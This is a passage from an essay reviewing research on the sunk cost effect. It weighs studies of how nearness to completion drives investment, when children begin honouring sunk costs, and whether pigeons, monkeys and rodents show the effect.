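Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, repeated and extended the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They found that nearness to completion again strongly affected people's intentions to invest, and they found no sign of the usual sunk cost effect. They explain this as goal substitution. A company starts a project to make a profit, but as the project advances, finishing it becomes a goal in itself and profit matters less.

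A treasure-hunt game that Roth and colleagues describe fits this view. Players paid to sail to an island and then paid again to dig. Most of them ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. A more expensive voyage brought them no closer to the treasure, so it raised the sunk cost without adding any progress.

The completion effect may also be connected to prospect theory. Ting cites a proposal by Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) that people work harder near a goal because of diminishing sensitivity. This works if people take the finished project as their reference point and experience the remaining work as a loss. Under the square-root formula, reducing the remaining work from 9 units to 8 shrinks that loss by only about 0.17λ, while completing the last unit shrinks it by λ. Diminishing sensitivity would then explain both why the storm seems minor to the ticket buyer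 and why the last step of a project seems especially valuable.

Donna Boehne and Paul Paese ran a more stringent test of the completion effect by letting participants calculate what the project was worth. In *Deciding Whether to Complete or Terminate an Unfinished Project* (2000), the project was either 10% or 90% complete and had cost either a little or a lot. Ting reports that participants were willing to invest more at 90% but not at 10%, regardless of how much had already been spent.

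*Looking forward and looking back* (Moon, 2001) found that money spent and degree of completion each affected commitment among 340 participants, and that the effect of money depended on how complete the project was. The relationship between money spent and commitment was curved, whereas Garland had found a straight line in 1990. If it is curved, an experiment that compares only a low and a high amount could miss the effect of money. Moon's result is a good reason not to conclude that sunk costs never matter in projects, but it doesn't overturn the finding that completion often matters more.

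### When finishing is worth it

Continuing because a project is nearly done can be sensible. Suppose a project has a budget of 10 and its expected revenue has fallen to 5, so it would not be worth starting now. If only 1 remains to be spent, finishing yields a gain of 4, but if 9 remains, finishing yields a loss of 4. A manager who ignores sunk costs should therefore quit this project while more than half the budget remains and finish it once less than half remains.

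Much of the evidence is hard to interpret, because people who prefer to finish a nearly complete project may just have noticed that finishing it is cheap. The plane scenario doesn't rule this out, because neither comparison version offered the same plane for the same further cost. Building the $10 million plane from scratch, for example, cost ten times as much as finishing one.

Boehne and Paese gave people the figures they needed to calculate a project's value, but this helps only if the correct answer doesn't depend on progress. Otherwise, people who calculate correctly will also continue more often when a project is 90% complete than when it is 10% complete. An experimenter can make finishing unprofitable even at 90%, so that anyone who continues gives up money. A cleaner approach is to keep the remaining cost, the odds and the payoff the same for everyone and change only how far along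 people are.

Ting did this with 186 students and a bingo cage. On each of 30 trials, students could pay points to draw balls, without putting any back, until they found the winning one. Half started with ten balls in the cage. The others started with fifteen but drew the first five for free. If those five draws were unsuccessful, they had the same number of balls left, prices and prizes as the first group, and differed only in being further along. Ting set the prices so that paying for a draw stopped being worthwhile after the seventh.

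Excluding trials that ended with the winning ball, students with free draws paid for 5.32 draws on average, compared with 4.75 for those without. They were also more likely to keep paying after the seventh draw. Because the five extra draws cost them nothing, neither wasted money nor a wish to recover it can easily explain the difference.

The effect was small, and the students had little reason to be careful because the points had no cash value and the unprofitable draws returned on average only a few percent fewer points than the students spent on them. Ting also points out that students with free draws won more often, so they had more points to spend and may have worried less about losing them.

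Ting also found that students paid for fewer draws when they cost more (4.80 compared with 5.30), and presents this as evidence that higher sunk costs reduce escalation. But the higher prices applied to the next draw as well as to earlier ones. The first paid draw returned about 130% of its cost in the expensive condition and 340% in the cheap one, so students had a good reason to stop sooner regardless of past spending.

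A second experiment tested whether the goal itself seems more valuable as people approach it. Ting had 151 students solve word puzzles to win a coffee mug and varied the difficulty so that, by the halfway point, some were much closer to winning than others. The students then drew a rectangle to represent the mug, and Ting treated a larger rectangle as a sign that they valued the mug more. The rectangles averaged 11.28 square inches for those furthest from winning, 12.81 for the middle group and 14.39 for those closest. After adjusting for the number of puzzles solved, Ting found that the closest group also spent about four minutes longer on the next task than the furthest group.

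The extra time the closest students spent is weak evidence of an irrational wish to finish. They needed only about ten more answers, while the furthest students needed about twenty, so the mug was easier for them to win and worth more of their time. The rectangles are harder to explain this way, because being close to winning a mug doesn't make it bigger or better. However, drawing a larger rectangle is only an indirect measure of wanting the mug more.

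## Whether children and animals show the effect

If the sunk cost effect comes from a rule against waste, young children and animals should show it less than adults do, because they rely less on abstract rules. Arkes and the psychologist Peter Ayton made this argument in *The Sunk Cost and Concorde Effects* (1999). They reviewed the studies available at the time and concluded that only older humans make the mistake.

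If young children and animals do not honor sunk costs, that would not rule out self-justification as the reason adults do, because a five-year-old or a pigeon may care less than an adult about having made a sensible decision.

### The lost ticket

Arkes and Ayton's main evidence about children came from a 1998 study by Webley and Plaisier, who asked 60 children aged 5 to 12 whether they would buy a ticket after losing either a ticket they had already bought or the same amount in cash. The losses are equal, but adults are more reluctant to buy after losing a ticket, because a second one seems to double the price.

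The youngest children, aged 5 and 6, hardly distinguished between the losses; 80% would replace a lost ticket and 70% would buy one after losing money. At ages 11 and 12, the figures were 20% and 90%. Fernandez-Duque and Baird (2019), in *Judgment and Decision Making in School-Age Children*, warn that each percentage comes from only ten children. Even so, a drop from 80% to 20% would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A 1986 study with 30 children in each age group also found that sixth graders treated the two losses differently and younger children did not. But each child answered both versions of the question, which may have encouraged consistent answers.

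The lost-ticket task is only a proxy for the sunk cost effect, because the earlier payment discourages rather than encourages further spending. The older children behaved like the people in Heath's experiments who stopped investing once they had exceeded a mental budget. The task may show when children start to keep mental accounts, but a child can keep such an account without feeling a need to continue something because it was expensive.

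Webley and Plaisier also asked children directly about sunk costs, as Sehl, Denison and Friedman (2024) describe in *Do children predict the sunk cost bias*. Children imagined that a family friend was driving them to the circus when the car broke down. They could go home or spend a week's allowance to take the bus. Some had paid for their circus ticket and others had received it as a gift, but children chose the bus in both cases.

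The lack of an effect fits Arkes and Ayton's claim about young children, but there was no relation to age, so 11- and 12-year-olds apparently didn't honor the cost of the ticket either. The circus may also have been so attractive that nearly every child would take the bus even with a free ticket, in which case having paid for the ticket couldn't raise the number much.

### Conflicting results in childhood

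Other researchers did find sunk cost choices in children. Jonathan Baron and colleagues asked children in 1993 how long they would stay at a bad film. According to Fernandez-Duque and Baird, half of the 63 children, from kindergarten to sixth grade, said they would stay longer if they had paid, and age made no difference. In another group of 103 children aged 7 to 15, 27% made a sunk cost choice, again with no age trend.

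One of Baron's questions shows how hard such answers are to interpret. Children imagined that they had worked hard on a drawing for an exhibition and then, at the last moment, quickly drew something they liked more. They split about evenly over which drawing to submit. Sehl and colleagues take this as a sign that past effort didn't influence the children, because guessing would produce an even split. But children who ignored past effort should mostly have submitted the drawing they liked more. Arkes and Blumer counted a similar split among adults on the ski-trip question as strong evidence of a sunk cost effect. The children may have been guessing, or they may have thought that judges would prefer the more careful drawing.

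Klaczynski and Cottrell (2004) found that sunk cost choices and appeals to "waste not" both declined between the ages of 8 and 14. They explained this with a dual-process theory, in which quick intuition and slower deliberation both contribute to decisions. The thought that something shouldn't go to waste comes to mind automatically, and older children are better at noticing when it doesn't apply. On this theory the youngest children should be the most susceptible, the opposite of what Arkes and Ayton predicted.

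Sehl and colleagues point out two problems with one of the stories in that study. A character had nearly finished a drawing when a better idea came along, but using the new idea meant erasing the drawing. Children may have disliked the thought of destroying it. Finishing it also took less work than starting over, which is a good reason to keep it. Either reason could have led children to favor the old drawing even if they didn't care about the effort already spent.

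Each theory could be right at a different age. Children might honor sunk costs more as they learn the rule against waste, then less as they learn its limits. To test this, researchers would need to ask people of all ages the same questions.

### The same questions from age 2 to 97

Hamzagic, Mah and colleagues (2025), in *Sunk-cost judgments across the child to adult lifespan*, tested for the sunk cost effect in two experiments. In the first, 682 participants aged 2 to 97 heard about Sally, who either baked a pizza herself or got a free one left over from a neighbor's party. In both versions the pizza didn't taste good, and participants said how much of it Sally would eat, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The researchers subtracted the answer for the free pizza from the answer for the homemade one, so a positive score meant a sunk cost effect.

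On average, children showed no sunk-cost effect. The effect appeared in adolescence, grew into adulthood and then stayed roughly level. The pattern was the same when 128 of the participants later answered a question about a film.

The second experiment, with 378 people aged 3 to 93, added a story about a hard and boring puzzle that was either a present or bought with one's own money. Some participants answered for themselves and others for Sally. Again, the effect was generally absent in young children and increased with age.

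The age at which the effect begins is less clear. Hamzagic and colleagues estimated it as the age at which they could be statistically confident that the average score was above zero. This was 13 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 11 for one's own pizza, 4 for Sally's pizza, 13 for one's own puzzle and 49 for Sally's puzzle. The last figure is not a plausible age for the effect to begin. A small effect takes more data to detect, so this method gives a late onset for small effects even if they are present in childhood.

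Age also explained little of the variation in scores. It accounted for 7% in the first experiment, and age, the choice of story and the point of view together accounted for 7% in the second. The youngest children may not have understood the questions. Many chose the top of the scale, perhaps because they think all pizza is good, and a child who has Sally finish both pizzas can't show a sunk cost effect. But leaving out children under five didn't change the overall pattern.

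The pizza story has another weakness, which affects the adults. Someone might eat more of a homemade pizza because they were proud of it, or less of a free one because they suspected it was party leftovers. Some of the increase in the effect with age could reflect these attitudes rather than a growing concern with past costs.

Still, neither experiment supports the claim that young children are the most susceptible. Most earlier studies found that sunk cost choices become less common in old age, but Hamzagic and colleagues found only a slight decline with the pizza and none with the puzzle. If older people do resist sunk costs better, they may have learned from experience when the rule against waste is useless. They also tend to dwell less on past losses, which would help them whether or not they follow the rule.

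### What young children expect people to do

*The development of the sunk cost bias* (Sehl, 2025) reports experiments with 990 children that tested in more detail what young children understand. In a typical story, a boy collects two identical rocks, one from a small hole that is easy to climb into and the other from a big hole that is hard to get into. He then learns that he can keep only one. Adults expected characters like this boy to keep the object that was harder to get, but children aged 5 to 7 chose each object about equally often.

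The children did take effort into account. When a character hadn't collected anything yet and could get only one object, they expected him to choose the one that was easier to get. They also expected characters to be sadder about losing the object that had taken more work, but did not conclude that someone would keep it for that reason.

Sehl and colleagues then prompted 180 children before asking which object the character would keep. Some children first said which rock had been harder to get, others said which one the boy would be sadder about losing, and a control group said which one came from the bigger hole. The correct answer to all three questions was the rock that had been harder to get, so each question drew attention to it.

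The control question was the only one that had no effect at any age. From about age 6, children who were asked about effort predicted more often than chance that the boy would keep the rock that was harder to get. Children who were asked about sadness did so from about six and a half, but across the whole age range their answers didn't differ significantly from the control group's. In other experiments, Sehl found that asking about waste had this effect at about 7, though not reliably.

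Attention alone can't explain these results, because the control question directed attention to the same rock. But a child who has just been asked which rock was harder to get may take the question as a hint about what matters in the story.

A child who can't predict other people's sunk cost choices might still make such choices. In one experiment, six-year-olds said what they would do themselves, and sunk costs still made no difference. But the children were imagining the situation, so their answers were also predictions. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* notes that most of the evidence on adults also comes from predictions about imagined situations. It suggests that children may acquire the necessary theory of mind, the ability to work out what people think and will do, relatively late.

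Past effort can matter to children at a younger age when they actually have something to give up. Sehl and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which, by age 6, children were less likely to share things they had worked to get. Children who ignore effort in a story may therefore still consider it in their own lives. However, the study didn't test the sunk cost effect, because the children weren't choosing between a costly option and a better one.

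### What this means for the rule against waste

The findings of Hamzagic and Sehl fit Arkes and Ayton's prediction better than the older studies do. If the effect does emerge around adolescence, people probably have to acquire something before they show it, but the evidence that this is a rule against waste is weaker. Fernandez-Duque and Baird report that children endorse "waste not" by age 9, several years before the age at which Hamzagic and colleagues found a consistent effect in most versions of their questions. Knowing the rule may not be enough, or children may need time to start applying it to past spending.

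The prompts raise a similar problem for the waste explanation. If adults keep the object that took more to get mainly to avoid waste, mentioning waste should be especially effective at making children think like adults, but mentioning effort worked at a younger age and more reliably. A supporter of the waste explanation could reply that five- and six-year-olds don't yet firmly grasp waste, which is more abstract than effort.

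Over the same years, children start to keep mental accounts, as the lost-ticket task suggests, and may become more concerned about looking foolish. The effect's late appearance is therefore compatible with loss framing and self-justification as well as with waste aversion.

### Pigeons, monkeys and rodents

For animals, Arkes and Ayton relied partly on a study of mother mice defending their litters against an intruder. If past investment mattered, a mother who had raised a large litter should have kept defending it fiercely after experimenters removed some pups. Instead, mothers matched their defense to the number of pups left. This is good evidence that mice ignore past investment when defending their young, but natural selection has had a long time to shape that behavior, and animals may do worse at tasks their ancestors never faced.

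In 2005 Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino gave pigeons a sunk cost task, which Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012) describe in *Providing a reinforcement history that reduces the sunk cost effect*. A pigeon pecked a key for food without knowing how many pecks it would take. The number was 10 on half of the trials, 40 on a quarter, 80 on an eighth, and 160 on the remaining eighth. At any time the pigeon could peck another key to abandon the trial and start a new one.

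A pigeon that has pecked 10 times without getting food must be on one of the longer trials. Finishing it takes another 70 pecks on average:

(30 × 0.5) + (70 × 0.25) + (150 × 0.25) = 70

A new trial takes only 45 pecks on average, even if the pigeon always finishes it. Quitting every trial after 10 unrewarded pecks lowers the average to about 21 pecks per reward, so the pigeon should quit as soon as the tenth peck brings no food.

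Three of the four pigeons persisted past the point where they should have quit, but none did when the key changed color to mark the tenth peck and later milestones. This suggests that the pigeons persisted because they had lost count and couldn't tell when to quit, rather than because they were attached to their investment.

Macaskill and Hackenberg found that persistence also depends on experience. Five of their six pigeons persisted on the original schedule, and four still did when every requirement was four times as large and persisting took an average of 99 extra pecks per reward. They then made quitting much more attractive by reducing only the shortest requirement. After the pigeons learned to quit under those conditions, they were less likely to persist in some conditions where they had persisted before. Fujimaki and Sakagami's *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes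 the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2016) also traces pigeons' sunk cost choices to what the birds have learned about work and reward, so neither explanation requires an abstract rule.

Another pigeon experiment is harder to explain by uncertainty about when to quit. In *Sunk Cost*, Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe (2012) trained eight pigeons to peck 30 times at one color or 15 times at another. After 5 to 25 pecks at the 30-peck color, the birds could either finish the remaining pecks or switch to the other color for 15 pecks. When both options took 15 more pecks, they stayed with the original color 71% of the time. When staying took 20 more pecks, they still stayed 44% of the time.

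These birds had already learned matching tasks, which typically reward an animal for choosing the color it has just seen. That habit could have made them more likely to stay, but the bias also appeared in later experiments where the birds could finish on the key they had started with. The results may also reflect the completion effect, because a bird that has made 15 of 30 pecks is halfway to food.

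Watzek and Brosnan (2020), in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, tested the role of uncertainty in primates. Monkeys used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target until they earned a food pellet. This took one second on half of the trials, five seconds on a quarter, and seven seconds on the remaining quarter. After one second without a reward, a monkey needed another five seconds on average to finish, compared with three and a half for a new trial, so it should have quit. Many persisted, especially the rhesus macaques. The monkeys quit more often as they gained experience, and also when the background changed color to show that the trial was a long one. But unlike the pigeons in Navarro and Fantino's experiment, they still often persisted despite the signal.

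Watzek and Brosnan also report that, with the same time left in a trial, monkeys were more likely to finish if they had already tracked the target for longer. This comparison is less convincing because the monkeys didn't know how much time was left. Three seconds into a five-second trial, a monkey might need two more seconds or four, as far as it can tell. A monkey five seconds into a seven-second trial needs exactly two, so the monkey that has invested more also has better prospects.

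In a 2018 study of waiting, rats, mice and humans were all more likely to wait until the end if they had already waited longer. Uncertainty is a less likely cause in this study. Rodents waited for food while a sound indicated how much time was left. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* describes the human version, in which people watched a download bar before seeing a four-second video clip.

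Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argue that this pattern is a statistical illusion. Suppose a rat is hungrier on some trials than on others and quits early when it isn't very hungry. Trials that reach ten seconds will mostly be ones on which it was hungry, so it will probably finish them even if the time already spent has no influence. The monkey comparison could have the same problem. In a reply, *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, MacDonald, Schmidt and colleagues report that the time rats spent waiting influenced them only after they had decided to accept an offer, which Ott's explanation does not obviously predict.

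Uncertainty therefore explains much of the persistence in pigeons but probably not all of it in monkeys. Watzek and Brosnan suggest that animals may use past investment as a rough guide to what continuing will bring, which works well when rewards usually follow sustained effort. Loss framing may also contribute, since capuchins and rhesus macaques, like people, take more risks when an experimenter presents the same options as losses rather than gains.

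None of these explanations depends on a rule against waste, so Arkes and Ayton were wrong if they meant that only such a rule could produce this kind of persistence. But the animals all faced something like a progress decision, with food at the end. Their behavior may help explain why people finish failing projects, but it does little to explain why someone would go out in a blizzard to use a ticket.
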